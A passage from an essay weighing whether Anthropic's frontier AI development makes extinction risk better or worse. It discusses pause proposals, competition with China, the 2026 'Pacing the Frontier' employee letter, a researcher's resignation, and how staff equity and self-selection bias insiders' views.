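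Lifland considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and supports his calls for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He mainly disagrees about what it would take to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can do this, while Lifland expects it to need many years of slower development. Lifland would also prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research to a system that blocks individual models, because it will be hard to settle whether a given model is too dangerous.

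### China and the case against a pause

The United States could not slow development for many years on its own if China kept going. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

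Amodei rejects a pause, and on China he has mostly argued for staying ahead. Clark (2025) urged a House committee to close the loopholes through which Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. In a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. In his June essay, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies, an idea The Decoder called Cold War logic. The coalition would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and make membership attractive enough that other countries would want to join.

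In September, the third step of his plan was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that proved possible. In November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. So he does not oppose all cooperation, but he still puts much more effort into export controls than into a deal.

He wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In November, Parekh reports, he wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By his own estimates, then, a two-year delay would outlast the American lead, so the United States would also have to slow China down, through tighter controls or an agreement.

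Export controls could do part of this. Amodei credits them with much of America's lead, and he supports three bills that would tighten them. But they add little to Anthropic's offset, because the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022, for national security reasons and before Anthropic had much influence. A longer lead also doesn't guarantee more caution, as the GPT-3 episode showed.

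Amodei's other argument against a pause has changed with time. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares doing alignment research on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time too. In June he complained that Congress can take several years to act while AI advances far more quickly, which was already a reason to want more time in 2023.

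Nobody can measure how much Amodei's public doubts about a deal with China, which Bensinger criticised, have reduced the chance of one, but even a small reduction could matter. If a law would cut risk by 2 percentage points and Anthropic makes it 20 percentage points more likely to pass, Anthropic lowers expected risk by 0.4 points. If a deal with China would cut risk by 40 points and Amodei's doubts make it just one percentage point less likely, he raises expected risk by the same 0.4 points.

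## What insiders and outside researchers conclude

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these calculations, so it makes sense to ask what people close to the work believe. Many of them stated their views publicly in 2026.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

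On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared that evening's signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

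| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

(Google DeepMind's share is slightly too high, because some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google.)

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. This fits the company's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI, although signing is also easier when your chief executive has signed. Nine in ten people at Anthropic didn't sign, but we can infer little about their views from that, since some may not have seen the letter in time.

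The letter, signed by people at several rival companies, says that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This supports one premise of the least-bad defence, but MIRI could cite the same sentence as an admission that the companies are racing. The letter doesn't address whether Anthropic makes the race safer.

The seventy signatories who left comments disagree about a lot. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell calls it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to keep them under control. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude, writes that the models do more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous.

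Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 to 20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of disaster, it would close immediately, and the engineers wouldn't begin a joint statement by promising better commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. The letter therefore states the minimum that more than a thousand people could agree on, and some of them think the danger is much greater.

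### One researcher leaves and another stays

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they didn't trust any rival to be as responsible.

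Coxon rejected the least-bad defence after working among people who believe it. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he argued that preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which is close to what MIRI wants.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. Giving up that money is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. He still has equity in OpenAI. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he also acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets.

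He told Axios he feared that the pressure to race would lead Anthropic to compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he hadn't seen it do so. This last point, which is in Anthropic's favour, may be the most informative thing he said, because a man who has just resigned in protest has little reason to say it unless he believes it. But he was there for only four months and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so he may not have seen many of the decisions that matter most.

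Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. The Next Web quotes his reply, in which he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself.

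Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July letter and largely agree about the danger, but they disagree about whether someone who holds that view should keep working at Anthropic.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. Glover expected a famous person's refusal to matter far more than an obscure one's, but few people outside the industry had heard of Coxon. Other researchers have resigned with similar warnings and received much less attention, so nobody who leaves can count on the same attention. Amodei published his September essay within a week of the resignation. The resignation may have influenced him, but he had already signed the July letter.

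### Why some worried researchers stay

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also recommended Coxon's thread. Marks wrote that companies keep developing AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise misuse it or build it less safely. He described the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He stays because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

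Joe Carlsmith gave a much longer justification in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* when he joined the company in November 2025, before he helped write *Claude's Constitution*. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that its medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable reason to try to build it is that someone else might do so anyway. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let Anthropic or its rivals proceed.

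Even so, he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can study alarming behaviour in the newest models, share what it learns, set an example and argue for regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

This applies the counterfactual standard by intuition. Carlsmith points out that doing so is difficult because you also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Many of the people most worried about AI work there, and he concedes that he is adding to that concentration. He is also wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing good things at a severe cost to its business.

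Carlsmith thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. An employee normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but a particular job can be an exception. He knows safety researchers who he thinks do good at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. If he is right about them, the fact that thoughtful people work at Anthropic is only weak evidence that the company does good.

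One reader complained that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for not taking the job at Anthropic. The complaint is understandable, since many of his premises could have come from MIRI. But Carlsmith doesn't think they imply that Anthropic should shut down alone, partly because some of its competitors say they would race no matter what anyone else did.

Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers asked him what conditions would justify that, and one quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky answered a similar question for himself. Karnofsky said he wouldn't decide based only on a model's capabilities. He would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to.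 If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would frighten the world into acting or whether people would laugh and continue the race.

The signs may well be unclear in most cases, given how much trouble Anthropic has had interpreting its own tests. The decision would then depend on a political forecast by people whose company would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

### What staff stand to lose

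Another LessWrong reader asked Carlsmith why someone helping to shape Claude's character should hold equity that would lose value if he found the model unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to accept the equity, partly to donate some of the money and partly for his own security and his family, but said he might give it up later.

Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said equity had almost no effect on their decisions. They thought they were more biased by their friends, their high-status job and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which applies to all these pressures.

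Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires or worth tens of millions, and reports that staff are looking for ways to give money away. According to the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic has promised to match relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. This could extend the conflict of interest beyond the company, because a nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to go easy on Anthropic even if none of the nonprofit's staff own shares.

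Employees also can't always speak freely. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish writing about his work there, but not his other writing, and in March 2026 he published a long essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Anthropic once used secret agreements that barred people from disparaging it. It no longer uses or enforces them, but the silence of people who left under those agreements shouldn't count as approval.

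Even if nobody had a financial interest, people's choice of employer would distort the evidence. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers split evenly on whether Anthropic does more good than harm, and 30 per cent of those who think it does more good take a job there, compared with 3 per cent of those who think it does more harm.

| | Think it does good | Think it does harm | Share who think it does good |
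|---|---|---|---|
| Join Anthropic | 150 | 15 | 91% |
| Stay outside | 350 | 485 | 42% |

Even if the field as a whole were evenly divided, Anthropic's staff would overwhelmingly approve of the company and outsiders would mostly disapprove. We therefore learn little from hearing that an employee thinks Anthropic does good, or that a critic who has spent years at MIRI thinks it does harm.

An insider's statement is better evidence when it is awkward for their own side. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Hubinger admitted that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and he is in a good position to know. His estimate of the danger is weaker evidence, because Anthropic attracts people who already worry about extinction. Marks says that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. If so, financial interest probably isn't suppressing their fears entirely,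 since senior staff usually have more equity to lose.

Some people suspect that the warnings are marketing, because a dangerous product sounds powerful. That could explain some statements by executives, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon's warnings, because he gave up his equity and asked other researchers to consider following him.

A survey with a properly chosen sample would avoid some of these problems. The 2022 survey of machine learning researchers about extinction included no questions about Anthropic, which hadn't yet released a model to the public. A useful survey would ask safety researchers whether Anthropic makes extinction more or less likely and record where they work, so readers could compare the answers of Anthropic staff with those of outsiders.

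### Outsiders with different verdicts

Ryan Greenblatt, the outside safety researcher whose risk estimate Gan cites, agrees with Amodei that AI poses massive risks. But he thought Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* implied that Anthropic could keep the danger reasonable if it had a small lead and used the time carefully. Greenblatt wrote that he didn't think Anthropic "has this covered", and that the risk would be very high even if it led. He expected many of Anthropic's alignment and safety staff to agree with him, and later statements by Hubinger and Marks suggest that at least some do.

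Greenblatt applied an absolute standard. A company can fall far short of handling the problem adequately and still make the outcome better than it would have been without that company.

Someone who once worked at MIRI made roughly that argument in an online discussion, writing that it was "probably good" that Anthropic had pushed the frontier. The commenter thought many arguments against doing so were wrong, and that the world would probably be worse if Anthropic's staff had resisted more. But the commenter also accused the company's leaders of either dishonesty or negligence in predicting whether they would push the frontier. The comment is more a judgement than an argument, because it doesn't estimate how much time was lost or how much safety was gained.

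A commenter in *Use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously* came to the opposite conclusion, that Anthropic's added contribution to safety probably doesn't make up for its contribution to the race. The commenter thinks Anthropic is more likely to make the race worse than to have its advantage over OpenAI and Google DeepMind be what secures a good future. In terms of the break-even condition, the commenter is betting that *a* is large and that the safety lead seldom decides the outcome.

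In *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically*, the blogger awestover regrets having singled out Anthropic when criticising Amodei for building superintelligence despite his own estimate of the danger. Awestover advises people who work on making AI more capable, and who can't be persuaded to switch to safety or leave AI, to go to Anthropic, with Google DeepMind as the second choice. Awestover thus compliments Anthropic's safety culture, but still treats working on capabilities there as worse than not working on them at all.

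*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic's employees tend to be too optimistic about the company, and that people on LessWrong are too pessimistic about its leaders' intentions. A commenter replied that good intentions matter less than a leader's willingness to take dangerous steps to gain power. Amodei's colleagues are well placed to judge whether he is sincere, but they can't know what he would do if stopping meant losing the race, and he may not know either.
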